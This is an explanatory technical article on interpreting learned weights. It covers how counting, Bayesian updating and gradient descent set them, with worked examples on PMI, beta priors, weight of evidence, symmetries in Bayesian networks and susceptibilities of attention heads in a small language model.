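# How to Tell What the Weights in a Vector Mean: Context and the Algorithm That Produced Them

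## What a weight is, and what it means to interpret one

A weight is a number that a learning procedure sets and a model then applies, unchanged, to every input. A weight vector is an ordered list of weights that belong to one word, one feature, one decision or one unit of a neural network. A small regression model may have two weights, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions. To interpret a weight is to say what its value means. A social scientist might interpret the weights in a model of pupils' grades to learn something about the pupils, while an engineer might want to know what a network will do if one of its weights is changed.

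Weights were easier to interpret when people chose them. According to *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), McCulloch and Pitts, two pioneers of neural networks, set every connection in their small networks by hand to compute logical functions, and the values were readable. Learned weights are set by a training procedure, so anyone who wants to know what one is for has to work it out afterwards.

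### From weights to outputs

The basic use of a weight vector is a weighted sum. The model multiplies each input x by its weight w and adds up the products:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A neural network repeats this step many times. In the University of Rochester's course notes *neural networks*, each unit uses its own weight vector to compute a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The weight vectors of a layer's units, stacked as rows, form a weight matrix, in which a missing connection is a weight of zero. Each unit then usually passes its sum through a fixed function, such as one that keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is an activation, a number that the model computes anew for each input.

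In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. The arithmetic in a line of code such as y = x + 5 is clear, but a reader can't tell what the line means without knowing what x and y are. Similarly, Olah explains that a weight describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so a reader has to understand both sets of activations to understand the weight.

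An embedding is a vector that represents a word or other item inside a model. In a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own row in a table, and the numbers in that row are weights. When the model processes a sentence, it turns each token's row into further vectors, called activations, that depend on the surrounding words. People use "embedding" for both the rows and the activations, which causes some confusion.

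### Three procedures that set weights

Counting, Bayesian updating and gradient descent can all produce the weights in a weighted sum. For example, a hypothetical spam filter might need a weight for the word "invoice", which occurs in 20 of 100 spam messages and 10 of 100 ordinary ones.

A counting procedure might set the weight to the natural logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in other mail. The ratio here is 2, so the weight is 0.69.

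A Bayesian procedure starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown rates before the data come in, and uses the data to update it into a posterior. If the prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the posterior's average rates are 21/102 and 11/102, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.65. With more messages, the gap between 0.65 and 0.69 would close.

Gradient descent does neither of these things. It needs a loss, a measure of the model's error. A common one is cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, averaged over examples. (For a language model the right answer is the token that actually comes next.) The procedure starts from arbitrary weights and changes all of them repeatedly by small steps that reduce the loss L:

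new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as this weight changes while the others stay fixed. If the filter uses the standard logistic function to convert its weighted sum into a probability of spam, and its only inputs are a constant term and the word "invoice", then under gradient descent the weight for "invoice" settles at 0.81. This is the logarithm of the ratio between two odds (20 to 80, and 10 to 90). If we add a second word, "attached", that occurs in exactly the same messages, and both weights start at zero, each ends up at about 0.41. The counting procedure would still give each word 0.69.

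Any of these values can go in the same place in a formula, and the stored number doesn't show which procedure produced it.

### Three questions in one

Someone who asks what a weight means may want to know what quantity it estimates, how it affects the model's output, or what it represents in the world. In simple models, the answers are so similar that people rarely distinguish them.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, use an example that makes it possible to pull them apart. An imaginary researcher has grades from Portuguese schools, on a scale from 0 to 20, and wants to know how language skills and mathematical skills go together. She subtracts the average Portuguese grade, 12.55, from each pupil's grade and fits a straight line:

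predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The weight 0.77 is an estimate of the slope in the wider population that the pupils come from, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. Within the model, one more point in Portuguese raises the prediction by exactly 0.77, whatever is true of real pupils. If grades measure the skills and a straight line is a fair description, 0.77 also represents the strength of an association between the two skills. It does not measure what a term of extra Portuguese lessons would do to a pupil's maths, and someone who treats the change in the prediction as a fact about real pupils will get that effect wrong.

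The answers can also differ completely. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026), researchers predicted people's decisions from magnetic recordings of their brains. They warn that such a decoder can put weight on a brain source with no relevant signal, just to cancel noise that the source shares with others. The weight improves the prediction, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the source takes part in the decision.

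*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes the two kinds of interpretation that people most often confuse. A model-directed interpretation explains how the model arrives at its outputs and how it would react to changes. A world-directed interpretation treats parts of the model as representing parts of its target. Duede accepts that a deep network as a whole represents something, since its inputs and outputs plainly do, but finds no good reason to believe that single units and weights generally represent single aspects of the world. This argument rests on a lack of evidence, so new evidence could overturn it for particular networks.

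Freiesleben and colleagues take a similar view of their own example, in which a researcher replaces the straight line with a three-layer network. The mean squared error on fresh data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, though the improvement isn't due to the architecture alone, because the network also uses all the other information about the pupils. But no individual weight in the network has an obvious counterpart among pupils or skills any more.

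*Vector Theory* (2026), an essay on AI and culture, goes further and calls the weight matrices of contemporary AI "asemantic", meaning that we can calculate with them but there is nothing in them to read. This is a serious answer to the question about the world. It leaves the question about effects open, because we can measure the effects of anything we can calculate with.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They ask when a weight matters, meaning on which inputs the model's predictions change if they set the weight to zero. Setting a weight or component to zero and measuring what changes is called ablation. They count a weight as interpretable if a short description of those inputs still holds on text that wasn't used to write the description.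 They concede that this falls short of a full understanding. The definition makes a good test because such a description can turn out to be wrong, but passing the test doesn't show that the weight stands for anything.

### Four kinds of context

Whichever question one asks, a weight's value alone is rarely enough to answer it. The other information needed concerns the data used to fit the model, the model's other weights, the coordinate system and scale, or the input at hand. The following sections cover these in order.

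A weight's meaning depends most obviously on the data. The 0.77 describes pupils in Portuguese schools. The same procedure would give a different value in another country, and a 0.77 from a model of shoe sizes and body heights would have nothing to do with grades.

When a model has more than one weight, the meaning of each depends on the others. Adding a second word to the filter lowered the weight for "invoice" from 0.81 to 0.41, although the messages stayed the same. The dependence is stronger in a network with several layers. Suppose an input reaches a unit through a weight of 2, and the unit reaches the output through a weight of 3, with nothing in between. Raising the input by 1 raises the output by 6. If the second weight is −3, the output falls by 6, and if it is zero, the output doesn't change. The first weight is 2 in all three cases. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise note that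 a high value for one first-layer weight in their grade model may have a positive, neutral or negative effect, depending on the rest of the network.

Coordinates and scale are easy to overlook because changing them can change the weights without changing any prediction. If the Portuguese grades are put on a scale from 0 to 100, the weight of 0.77 becomes 0.154. If the average isn't subtracted, the constant changes from 10.46 to 0.80, because it now gives the predicted maths grade of a pupil with zero in Portuguese instead of one with an average Portuguese grade. Embeddings can also be rotated. Olah describes a word embedding in which singular versus plural, male versus female and large versus small are directions, and notes that one could rotate it until these directions line up with the coordinate axes. Before the rotation, a single coordinate may mix all of them. A table of word frequencies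 can't be rotated and still be read as frequencies, because rotation can make the numbers negative. In some networks, a layer applies a function to each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with single units. Olah calls this a privileged basis.

A weight's local effect is the change it makes to the output on one given input. Even in the straight-line model, this effect depends on the input. For a pupil with 12.55 in Portuguese, setting the weight of 0.77 to zero changes nothing, but for a pupil with 17.55 it lowers the prediction by 3.85. The differences are larger in a network, because a unit that replaces negative sums with zero blocks its incoming weights on some inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues show a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. A weight leading out of this unit transmits the response to a cat in one picture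 and to a car in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the same weight can belong to many circuits (groups of weights that together produce some behaviour) and contribute differently to each.

### The claim that the algorithm assigns the meaning

The claim that the learning algorithm determines what a weight means has a modest form and a strong form. In the modest form, the algorithm determines the *kind* of quantity: counts give frequencies, Bayesian updating gives summaries of belief, and gradient descent gives whatever lowered the loss. In the strong form, it determines what a particular weight in a particular model means. The spam filter is evidence against the strong form, because the same algorithm and the same messages produced two different values for the same word.

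One origin of the idea is a proposal by Linas Vepstas, a developer on the open-source AI project OpenCog, in a February 2019 mailing-list exchange. In classical symbolic systems, a relation between two items either holds or doesn't, so its value is one or zero. Vepstas wanted to keep the symbols and give the relations fractional weights. These weights would need a good update method, and he regarded deep learning as a very effective one, though others might be just as good. In the same exchange, his colleague Ben Goertzel defended a similar plan to use a deep network in the short term to supply weights for symbolic language patterns, because OpenCog's own graph could not take in as much data. Rob Freeman objected that fixing a network by learning removes its ability to hold several interpretations at once.

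In a message of January 2021, Linas Vepstas recommends separating the representation of the data from the algorithm. He sketches how one might learn a grammar as a product of three matrices, with Bayesian methods for two of them and a neural network for the third, or with other algorithms altogether. He is proposing that update methods are interchangeable, which is not yet a claim about meaning. If anything, it suggests that an entry's meaning depends less on the algorithm, because if different algorithms can fill the same matrix, a good part of what an entry means must come from its place in the grammar. He also notes that a table of fractional connections is a weighted graph, and that one can read it as a Markov matrix (a table of probabilities for moving from one item to another) if the weights sum to one. That reading depends on a property of the numbers, whatever produced them.

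The closest published argument to this claim is in Lillicrap and Kording (2019), *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights that nobody can follow. They conclude that researchers currently understand such networks best through their learning rules, loss functions and architectures. They also hold that most of the information in a working model comes from the world, through the data, and that this part has no short description. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes a similar view, that a network's specific computations and representations emerge from its architecture, objective and learning algorithm. Neither paper claims that the algorithm alone is enough to work out what an individual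 weight means.

Davies and Khakzar (2024) reject the shortcut more directly in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. They argue that an account of how a network learns may be useful for design decisions but is a separate matter from what the trained network represents and which procedures it carries out. Some philosophers would add, as Landau and Keren (2026) stress in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, that a state's content also depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Defending the strong claim against all of them would require finding weights whose interpretation stays the same when the data, the other weights, the coordinates and the input change.

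## Reading weights made by counting

Weights made by counting come closest to that standard. A program goes through a body of text, called a corpus, and counts how often each word appears near each other word. The counts go into a co-occurrence matrix, a table with a row for each word and a column for each context word. A word's row is its weight vector. *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) shows part of such a table for Wikipedia, in which the row for "cherry" has 442 in the "pie" column and 2 in the "computer" column. Anyone with the same text and the same definition of "near" (four words on either side, for example) can repeat the count and get the same numbers.

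Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, call a representation human-interpretable if each dimension has a specific meaning, and decodable if it is obscure but we can still recover the symbols behind it. A row of counts is human-interpretable, and no count in it depends on the others. Deleting the "computer" column, for example, leaves the 442 unchanged. This is less true of the weights people usually derive from counts.

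### From a count to a weight

An invented corpus contains 1,000 word pairs, each made up of a word and one of its neighbours. "Bank" occurs 40 times, "river" occurs 20 times, and the two occur together 8 times.

The simplest weight for "river" in the row for "bank" is the raw count, 8. Raw counts are hard to compare because a common word has high counts with almost every other word. Jurafsky and Martin make this point about context words such as "the" and "it", which occur next to many different words and so are not very informative about any of them.

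Dividing by the row's total gives a conditional probability:

P(river | bank) = 8/40 = 0.2

One in five of the neighbours of "bank" is "river". The direction matters here, because P(bank | river) is 8/20, or 0.4.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the count with what chance would produce:

PMI(bank, river) = log₂ [ P(bank, river) / (P(bank) × P(river)) ] = log₂ [ 0.008 / (0.04 × 0.02) ] = log₂ 10 = 3.32

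If the two words had nothing to do with each other, they would occur together about 0.8 times in 1,000 pairs. They occur together 8 times, which is ten times as often. A PMI of 0 means exactly as often as chance, and each further unit means a doubling. (With natural logarithms the same weight would be 2.30, so a reader has to know the base.)

Now suppose that "river" occurs 200 times and everything else stays the same.

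| | "river" occurs 20 times | "river" occurs 200 times |
|---|---|---|
| Count of the pair | 8 | 8 |
| P(river \| bank) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Count expected by chance | 0.8 | 8 |
| PMI | 3.32 | 0 |

"River" still makes up a fifth of the neighbours of "bank", but it now makes up a fifth of all neighbours too. The 0.2 is the right weight for guessing the next neighbour of "bank", and the PMI is the right weight for finding out whether the two words are associated at all.

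The choice of formula can reverse a comparison. In Jurafsky and Martin's table, "sugar" occurs more often with "cherry" (25 times) than with "strawberry" (19 times), but its PMI is higher with "strawberry" (5.51) than with "cherry" (3.30) because "strawberry" is much rarer in the table.

PMI also depends on text that contains neither word. If another 1,000 pairs are added to the invented corpus, all from football reports that mention neither "bank" nor "river", the count stays at 8 and the conditional probability at 0.2. But "river" now makes up half as large a share of the corpus, so the PMI rises from 3.32 to 4.32. In Jurafsky and Martin's worked example, leaving out text lowers the PMI. "Information" and "data" occur together 3,982 times, yet their PMI is only 0.09, because the example is simplified to five context words and "data" accounts for 48% of their occurrences. Measured against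 the whole of Wikipedia, the same 3,982 would give a far higher value. A PMI is therefore almost impossible to interpret unless its reference corpus is given.

The August 2026 release of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) keeps PMI weighting only in a web appendix. PMI is still worth knowing, partly because some neural embeddings approximate it.

### Grammatical contexts instead of neighbours

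A column can represent more than a neighbouring word. *Semantic Composition and Decomposition* (2014) uses a word together with its side, so "river" to the left of "bank" and "river" to the right of it are separate columns. Linas Vepstas makes each column a whole grammatical context.

Vepstas (2017), in *Connector Sets*, describes a program that first counts word pairs and computes their mutual information. It then links the words of each sentence into a tree, choosing the links with the highest total mutual information. For "Ben ate pizza", the ideal tree joins "Ben" to "ate" and "ate" to "pizza". Cutting the links leaves "ate" with one context, "Ben on the left and pizza on the right", and the program adds 1 to that coordinate in the row for "ate". Any other verb between "Ben" and "pizza" also gets a count in that column, which is how the method identifies words that behave alike.

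The coordinates are still readable. In Vepstas's first dataset, the largest weight in the row for "United" is 108, for the context with "the" on the left and "States" on the right. The same context with "Kingdom" in place of "States" has a weight of 16. But how far a context can be trusted depends on the parser that produced it. The fifth-largest weight, 14, belongs to a context with "the" twice on the left, which Vepstas dismisses as noise from bad parses. He presumes that nearly all of the remaining contexts for "United", out of 156 in total, are junk too. Neighbour counts avoid this problem because their columns are words that actually appear in the text.

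These vectors also reflect the corpus they were counted from, even where it represents English poorly. The first dataset came from Wikipedia, which describes things with "is" and "was", and Vepstas found hardly any verbs such as "ran" or "ate" in it. When he switched to a collection made up mostly of old novels from Project Gutenberg, "bed" was similar to "window" and "floor" to "table", and he remarked that the list felt like the 19th century.

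### Comparing two rows

Measuring how similar two words are requires comparing their whole rows, usually with the dot product, which multiplies the two weights in each column and adds up the results. With raw counts, the dot product is badly misleading. Over the five columns of Jurafsky and Martin's table, "cherry" has a dot product of 27,004 with "strawberry" and 44,443 with "information", purely because "information" is so frequent. The standard remedy is the cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and gives 0.97 for "strawberry" and 0.02 for "information".

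Vepstas came to distrust the cosine too. In *Cosine Similarity and PCA* (2017), he at first thought the results looked excellent, with a cosine of 0.98 for "he" and "she". Then he ranked about 322,000 word pairs and found the top of the list full of capitalised words, including names of characters. He attributed their high scores to fewer observations, which gave them fewer different contexts and so less opportunity to differ.

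*Explainable Patterns* (2021), a set of conference slides, gives a more theoretical reason: "Probability space is not Euclidean; it's a simplex." A simplex is the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. With three contexts, it is a triangle. Because the weights in a row sum to one, none can rise without another falling. Euclidean distance fits this space poorly because it makes a move from 0.50 to 0.51 ten times larger than a move from 0.001 to 0.002, although the second doubles how often a word occurs in that context.

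This is a good reason not to read distances between rows as distances between meanings. It is a weaker reason to give up the dot product. If each row holds conditional probabilities, the dot product of two rows is the chance that a context drawn at random from one matches a context drawn at random from the other. For "cherry" and "strawberry" that chance is 0.69, and for "cherry" and "information" it is 0.01, so in this example the trouble came from word frequency and not from the geometry. Vepstas's own replacement keeps the dot product and corrects it:

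MI(w, v) = log₂ [ (w · v) / ((w · ∗)(∗ · v)) ]

Here ∗ is the sum of all the rows. The frequencies of both words cancel, so the result measures how much the two rows overlap relative to how much they overlap with the whole vocabulary.

Other papers have addressed the same worry differently. *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) lists several measures made for probability distributions. They are based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an average of the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. *What the Vec?* (2018) shows that rows of PMI values also don't form a vector space, because they lie on a curved surface, but that adding and subtracting them still has a definite meaning.

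### How count weights mislead

The best-known fault of PMI is that it gives rare pairs too much weight. If two words each occur once in the 1,000 pairs, and occur together, their PMI is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97. This is three times the value for "bank" and "river", though it rests on a single co-occurrence that could be chance. The problem gets worse as the corpus grows. Vepstas's first dataset has 661,104 observations, so a word seen once in a context seen once would get 19.3. More than 15,000 of its 37,413 words occur only once, and he takes them to be mostly typos, foreign words and the like. When a row is sorted by PMI, the problem shows up as odd entries at the top with counts of 1 or 2.

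The crudest fix is to discard everything below a minimum count. A milder one raises the context words' counts to the power 0.75 before computing their probabilities, which makes rare contexts look more common than they are. In Jurafsky and Martin's table, this lowers the weight of "sugar" for "strawberry" from 5.51 to about 4.0. *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings* (2020) describes two more: multiplying each PMI by a factor that pulls it towards zero when the counts are low, and adding a constant to every count, which amounts to a simple prior. All of these fixes make the weights harder to interpret. The original 5.51 means that "strawberry" and "sugar" occur together 46 times as often as they would by chance, but the adjusted 4.0 has no such simple meaning.

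Pairs that never occur together cause a different problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Salle and Villavicencio (2019), in *Why So Down?*, sampled 100,000 word pairs for a Wikipedia corpus of 3.8 billion tokens and found that about 42% never co-occurred. A zero may mean that two words occur together less often than chance would predict, or that the corpus is too small. The expected count helps to tell which. A word that occurs 5 times in the invented corpus should occur with "bank" only 0.2 times by chance, so a zero is to be expected. It would be surprising for a word that occurs 200 times, because the expected count is then 8.

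The standard fix is positive PMI, which replaces every negative value with zero. Salle and Villavicencio tested what this loses, using vectors compressed to 300 dimensions. On analogy questions about meaning, vectors with all negative values removed scored 80.3%, the same as vectors that kept negative values down to −2. Vectors trained on the negative values alone scored 3.6% on those questions but 89.6% at labelling parts of speech, where random vectors scored 55.2%. So negative PMI seems to carry information mostly about grammar, and most users can do without it. These scores measure how useful the vectors are, not whether someone can still read a particular cell. In Jurafsky and Martin's table, "cherry" and "computer" occur together twice, far less often than chance predicts, and have a PMI of −6.7. "Strawberry" and "computer" never occur together. Positive PMI gives both pairs a weight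 of 0, the same as any pair that occurs exactly as often as chance predicts.

A row can also mix several senses of a word. Suppose 10 of the 40 occurrences of "bank" are riverbanks and 30 are financial, and all 8 co-occurrences with "river" belong to the riverbanks. Then P(river | bank) is 0.8 for one sense and 0 for the other, and the 0.2 in the table describes neither. The mixing is visible when the strongest contexts in a row fall into unrelated groups, such as "river" and "fishing" beside "loan" and "interest". *Corpus-Based Word Sense Disambiguation* describes Schütze's solution, which builds a vector for each occurrence by adding up the vectors of the words around it, then groups the occurrences into one cluster per sense. Another solution keeps the row unchanged and selects the columns relevant to the current context. In a doctoral thesis, McGregor makes this selection possible by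 keeping every dimension tied to corpus statistics, but it works only while the columns have names.

The last fault is invisible in the weight itself. Multiply everything in the invented corpus by 100, so that "bank" occurs 4,000 times in 100,000 pairs and "river" accompanies it 800 times. The conditional probability is still 0.2 and the PMI still 3.32, but the evidence is far better. Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, derives an approximate variance for a PMI computed with natural logarithms:

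variance ≈ 1/n(x,y) − 1/n(x) − 1/n(y) + 2n(x,y)/(n(x)n(y)) − 1/N

Here n(x,y) is the count of the pair, n(x) and n(y) are the counts of the words, and N is the number of pairs. Taking the square root and converting to base 2 gives a standard error of 0.38 for the small corpus and 0.04 for the large one. Two standard errors either way gives ranges of about 2.6 to 4.1 for the small corpus and 3.2 to 3.4 for the large one.

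Even the wider range is probably too narrow. The formula assumes that every pair is an independent draw, and Fan acknowledges that real text violates this. All 8 co-occurrences of "bank" and "river" might come from one article about a flood. It therefore helps to store the counts and the number of documents they came from next to the weight, because nobody can recover either from the 0.2.

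## Reading weights made by Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating produces a probability distribution over the values a weight could have. The distribution gets narrower as evidence accumulates, so its width shows how uncertain the weight is, which can't be read from a single number like 0.2.

In the invented corpus, "river" made up 8 of the 40 neighbours of "bank". Let w be the share of "river" among the neighbours of "bank" in all the text that the corpus is a sample of. Bayes' rule is:

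p(w | data) = p(data | w) × p(w) / p(data)

Here p(w) is the prior and p(w | data) is the posterior. The likelihood, p(data | w), is the probability of getting these data if w had a given value. The constant p(data) only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

For 8 successes in 40 independent trials, the likelihood is proportional to w⁸(1 − w)³². A convenient prior is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which is proportional to wᵃ⁻¹(1 − w)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + 8, b + 32). In effect, a and b are counts of imaginary successes and failures that the prior adds to the real ones.

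| Observed | Prior | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 40 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(9, 33) | 0.214 | 0.063 |
| 8 in 40 | Beta(10, 10) | Beta(18, 42) | 0.300 | 0.059 |
| 800 in 4,000 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(801, 3201) | 0.200 | 0.006 |
| 800 in 4,000 | Beta(10, 10) | Beta(810, 3210) | 0.201 | 0.006 |

### What the summary numbers mean

Beta(1, 1) treats every value of w between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under that prior, 0.214 is the probability that the next neighbour of "bank" will be "river". The standard deviation of 0.063 describes the remaining uncertainty about w, and the range within two standard deviations of the mean is about 0.09 to 0.34. Both numbers summarize the posterior, which peaks at 0.200, so two people can report different values for "the weight" if one uses the mean of 0.214 and the other uses the peak.

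The prior's contribution is easy to calculate here, because the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share. With Beta(10, 10), the prior counts as 20 trials and the data as 40:

0.300 = (20/60) × 0.5 + (40/60) × 0.2

The prior accounts for the entire difference between 0.2 and 0.3. A Beta(1, 1) prior counts as only 2 trials out of 42 and moves the mean by 0.014.

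Beta(10, 10) would be a reasonable prior for a coin, but it's a bizarre one for a word because it means expecting about half of the neighbours of "bank" to be "river". Yet its posterior has a slightly smaller standard deviation than the one from the flat prior (0.059 against 0.063), so a small standard deviation doesn't show that the prior was sensible. A better prior might start from the fact that "river" makes up 2% of the corpus. Beta(1, 49) has that mean and gives a posterior mean of 0.10, compared with 0.30 from Beta(10, 10). A reader who saw only these two weights, without the priors, couldn't tell that they came from the same 8 co-occurrences.

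With 4,000 observations, the choice between Beta(1, 1) and Beta(10, 10) hardly matters. The 0.006 still depends on the likelihood, which treats each neighbour as an independent draw, so it is probably too small for the same reason that the standard errors of PMI are.

### The weight of evidence

In one Bayesian formula the word "weight" has a precise meaning. According to *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), the idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878, and the statistician I. J. Good made it popular. For a hypothesis h, an alternative h′ and a piece of evidence e, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

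log [P(h | e) / P(h′ | e)] = log [P(h) / P(h′)] + log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

The left side is the posterior log-odds and the first term on the right is the prior log-odds. The last term, a log-likelihood ratio, is the weight of evidence. A positive weight favours h, a negative one favours h′, and zero means the evidence makes no difference.

The spam filter's counting weight of 0.69 for "invoice" fits this definition because it is the logarithm of the ratio between the word's rate in spam (20%) and its rate in ordinary mail (10%). If a quarter of all mail is spam, the prior log-odds are −1.10. Adding 0.69 gives −0.41, which is a 40% probability of spam. If half of all mail is spam, the same weight gives a 67% probability. The filter can therefore use the same weight for every user, even though the prior differs between inboxes.

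It also explains why gradient descent reached a weight of 0.81 for the same word. The absence of "invoice" is weak evidence too, with a weight of log(80/90), or −0.12. The fitted filter's weight is the difference between the weights for the word's presence and absence, which is 0.69 − (−0.12) = 0.81.

A weight of evidence has meaning only relative to an alternative hypothesis, h′. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses "not h" as the alternative to keep the calculations manageable, but notes that any alternative is allowed. Changing the alternative can reverse the weight's sign. For example, if "invoice" occurs in 40% of the messages from one's accountant, the word has a weight of −0.69 as evidence for spam against mail from the accountant.

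Good also derived the formula from a short list of requirements, and *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) reports that it is the only function, up to a constant, that meets them. One requirement is that the weights of two pieces of evidence add up, provided the second weight takes the first piece into account. For example, the word "attached", which occurs in exactly the same messages as "invoice", has a weight of 0.69 by itself but 0 once the filter has counted "invoice", because adding 0.69 again would count the same evidence twice.

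The two rates are uncertain, so the weight of evidence also has a posterior distribution. With flat priors and 100 messages of each kind, its mean is 0.67 and its standard deviation is 0.35. The 0.65 given earlier is the logarithm of the ratio of the two average rates, which is another summary of the same posterior. Zero is within two standard deviations of the mean, so these 200 messages are only weak evidence that "invoice" helps distinguish the two kinds of message.

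*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) describes a check for log-likelihood ratios that come from a fitted model. A true weight of evidence of 0.69 must occur twice as often under h as under h′. If messages that the filter scores at 0.69 are equally common in spam and ordinary mail, the score isn't a weight of evidence, whatever formula produced it.

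### Priors over a network's weights

A Bayesian neural network has a distribution for every weight. Bayes' rule is the same as before, although the posterior for a large network can only be approximated. The prior, however, is harder to interpret. Beta(10, 10) was a bad prior for "river", but the assumption it expressed about the word was clear. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a network's weights have no intuitive interpretation, and that priors that look sensible can have unintended effects on the posterior.

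The usual prior for each weight is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Suppose a network has one input, one layer of hidden units that replace negative sums with zero, and one output, and every weight has a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1. For an input of 1, the prior standard deviation of the output is 1 with 2 hidden units, 10 with 200, and 100 with 20,000. The same prior on each weight therefore implies very different priors on the output, depending on the size of the network. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) makes the more general point that the architecture and the prior on the weights jointly determine the prior on functions.

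Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, doubted that Gaussian priors reflect people's true beliefs about weights, so they examined networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. Fully connected networks had more extreme weights than a Gaussian would produce, and in convolutional networks, which process images in small patches, neighbouring weights were correlated. Priors with these properties improved performance on several image datasets. But they describe the weights that gradient descent tends to produce, and it would be a stretch to read them as beliefs about images.

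*Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) reviews methods that put the prior directly on the function a network computes, rather than on its weights. *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling* (2024) translates such priors back into priors on weights. Some of its priors include the belief that the output rises with the input. After the translation, the weights were no longer Gaussian, and many were correlated in patterns that depended on the prior. So even a simple belief about the function can't be split into separate beliefs about single weights.

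### Why averaging can destroy the meaning

The posterior mean was a good summary of w, but it can be worthless for a neural network, because different weights can produce the same function. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) calls a change to the weights a symmetry if it leaves the network's output the same for every input. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, is one example.

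*Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) uses the smallest network with this problem, which has one input, two hidden units, and a fixed output layer. The posterior has two equally good peaks, at (α, −α) and (−α, α). If both output weights are 1, each peak gives the same V-shaped function, α|x|. The average of the two peaks is (0, 0), and a network with those weights outputs zero for every input.

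As long as the prior treats the two units alike, both peaks remain however much data there is, and each weight keeps a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about α. The posterior for the share of "river" was wide because there was little evidence. Here it can stay wide even when the function is known almost exactly, because neither the data nor the prior determines which unit is called the first. A layer of 10 hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Averaging the *outputs* of networks drawn from the posterior avoids the problem, because every ordering gives the same output.

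Rescaling is another symmetry. If a unit replaces negative sums with zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves its contribution to the next layer unchanged. An incoming weight of 2 with an outgoing weight of 3 is equivalent to 6 with 1. The data constrain only the product, much as they constrain only the sum of two weights on identical inputs. But a Gaussian prior gives these pairs different probabilities. If the data put the product at 6, the most probable pair has both weights at about 2.45, and this even split comes from the prior, however large the dataset.

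### Reading a language model through a posterior

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, found a use for a posterior that doesn't require reading single weights. They studied a small language model with 3 million weights, trained by gradient descent. It has two layers of eight attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They examined how changes to one head's weights affect the model's predictions, using a posterior to decide which changes to consider.

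Since the full posterior is out of reach, they define a local one around the trained weights w*:

p(w) ∝ exp[ −nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² ]

The first term makes weights with a high loss L improbable. The second acts as a Gaussian prior centred on w*, and a larger γ holds the weights closer to it. To draw samples, the researchers take repeated small steps that lower this penalty, add random noise to each step, and record the weights along the way.

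Baker and colleagues vary the weights of one head while keeping the others fixed. For each sample of the weights, they record the loss on text in general and on one particular token in its context. The *susceptibility* of the head for that token is minus the covariance between the general loss and the token's loss relative to the general loss. After standardisation, a negative value means that changes that damage the model overall also tend to make the token less probable, and they then say that the head expresses the token. A positive value means that damaging changes tend to make the token more probable, so the intact head seems to hold it back, which they call suppression.

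They computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which included code, legal opinions and scientific papers. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. The first pattern was nearly the same for all heads and was related to where words begin and end. It explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second.

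The second pattern separated the five heads in the model's "induction circuit" from the other eleven. Earlier work with ablations had found that these five heads together continue repeated sequences. For example, if "Prior Art" has appeared before, they make "Art" more likely after the next "Prior". The same separation appeared in all four models that the researchers trained from different random starting points. This is good evidence that susceptibilities pick up real structure, because the analysis used no information about which heads belonged to the circuit. However, the pattern accounts for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. A third pattern partly matched heads already known to deal with closing brackets.

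The sign of a susceptibility can change with the context. For one first-layer head, "to" has a positive susceptibility in ordinary English sentences from scientific papers and a negative one as part of a typesetting command for an arrow. For a second-layer head, the slash has a positive susceptibility in web addresses and a negative one in phrases like "either/or". The label "suppresses slashes" would therefore be partly wrong for this head, because it doesn't specify which slashes.

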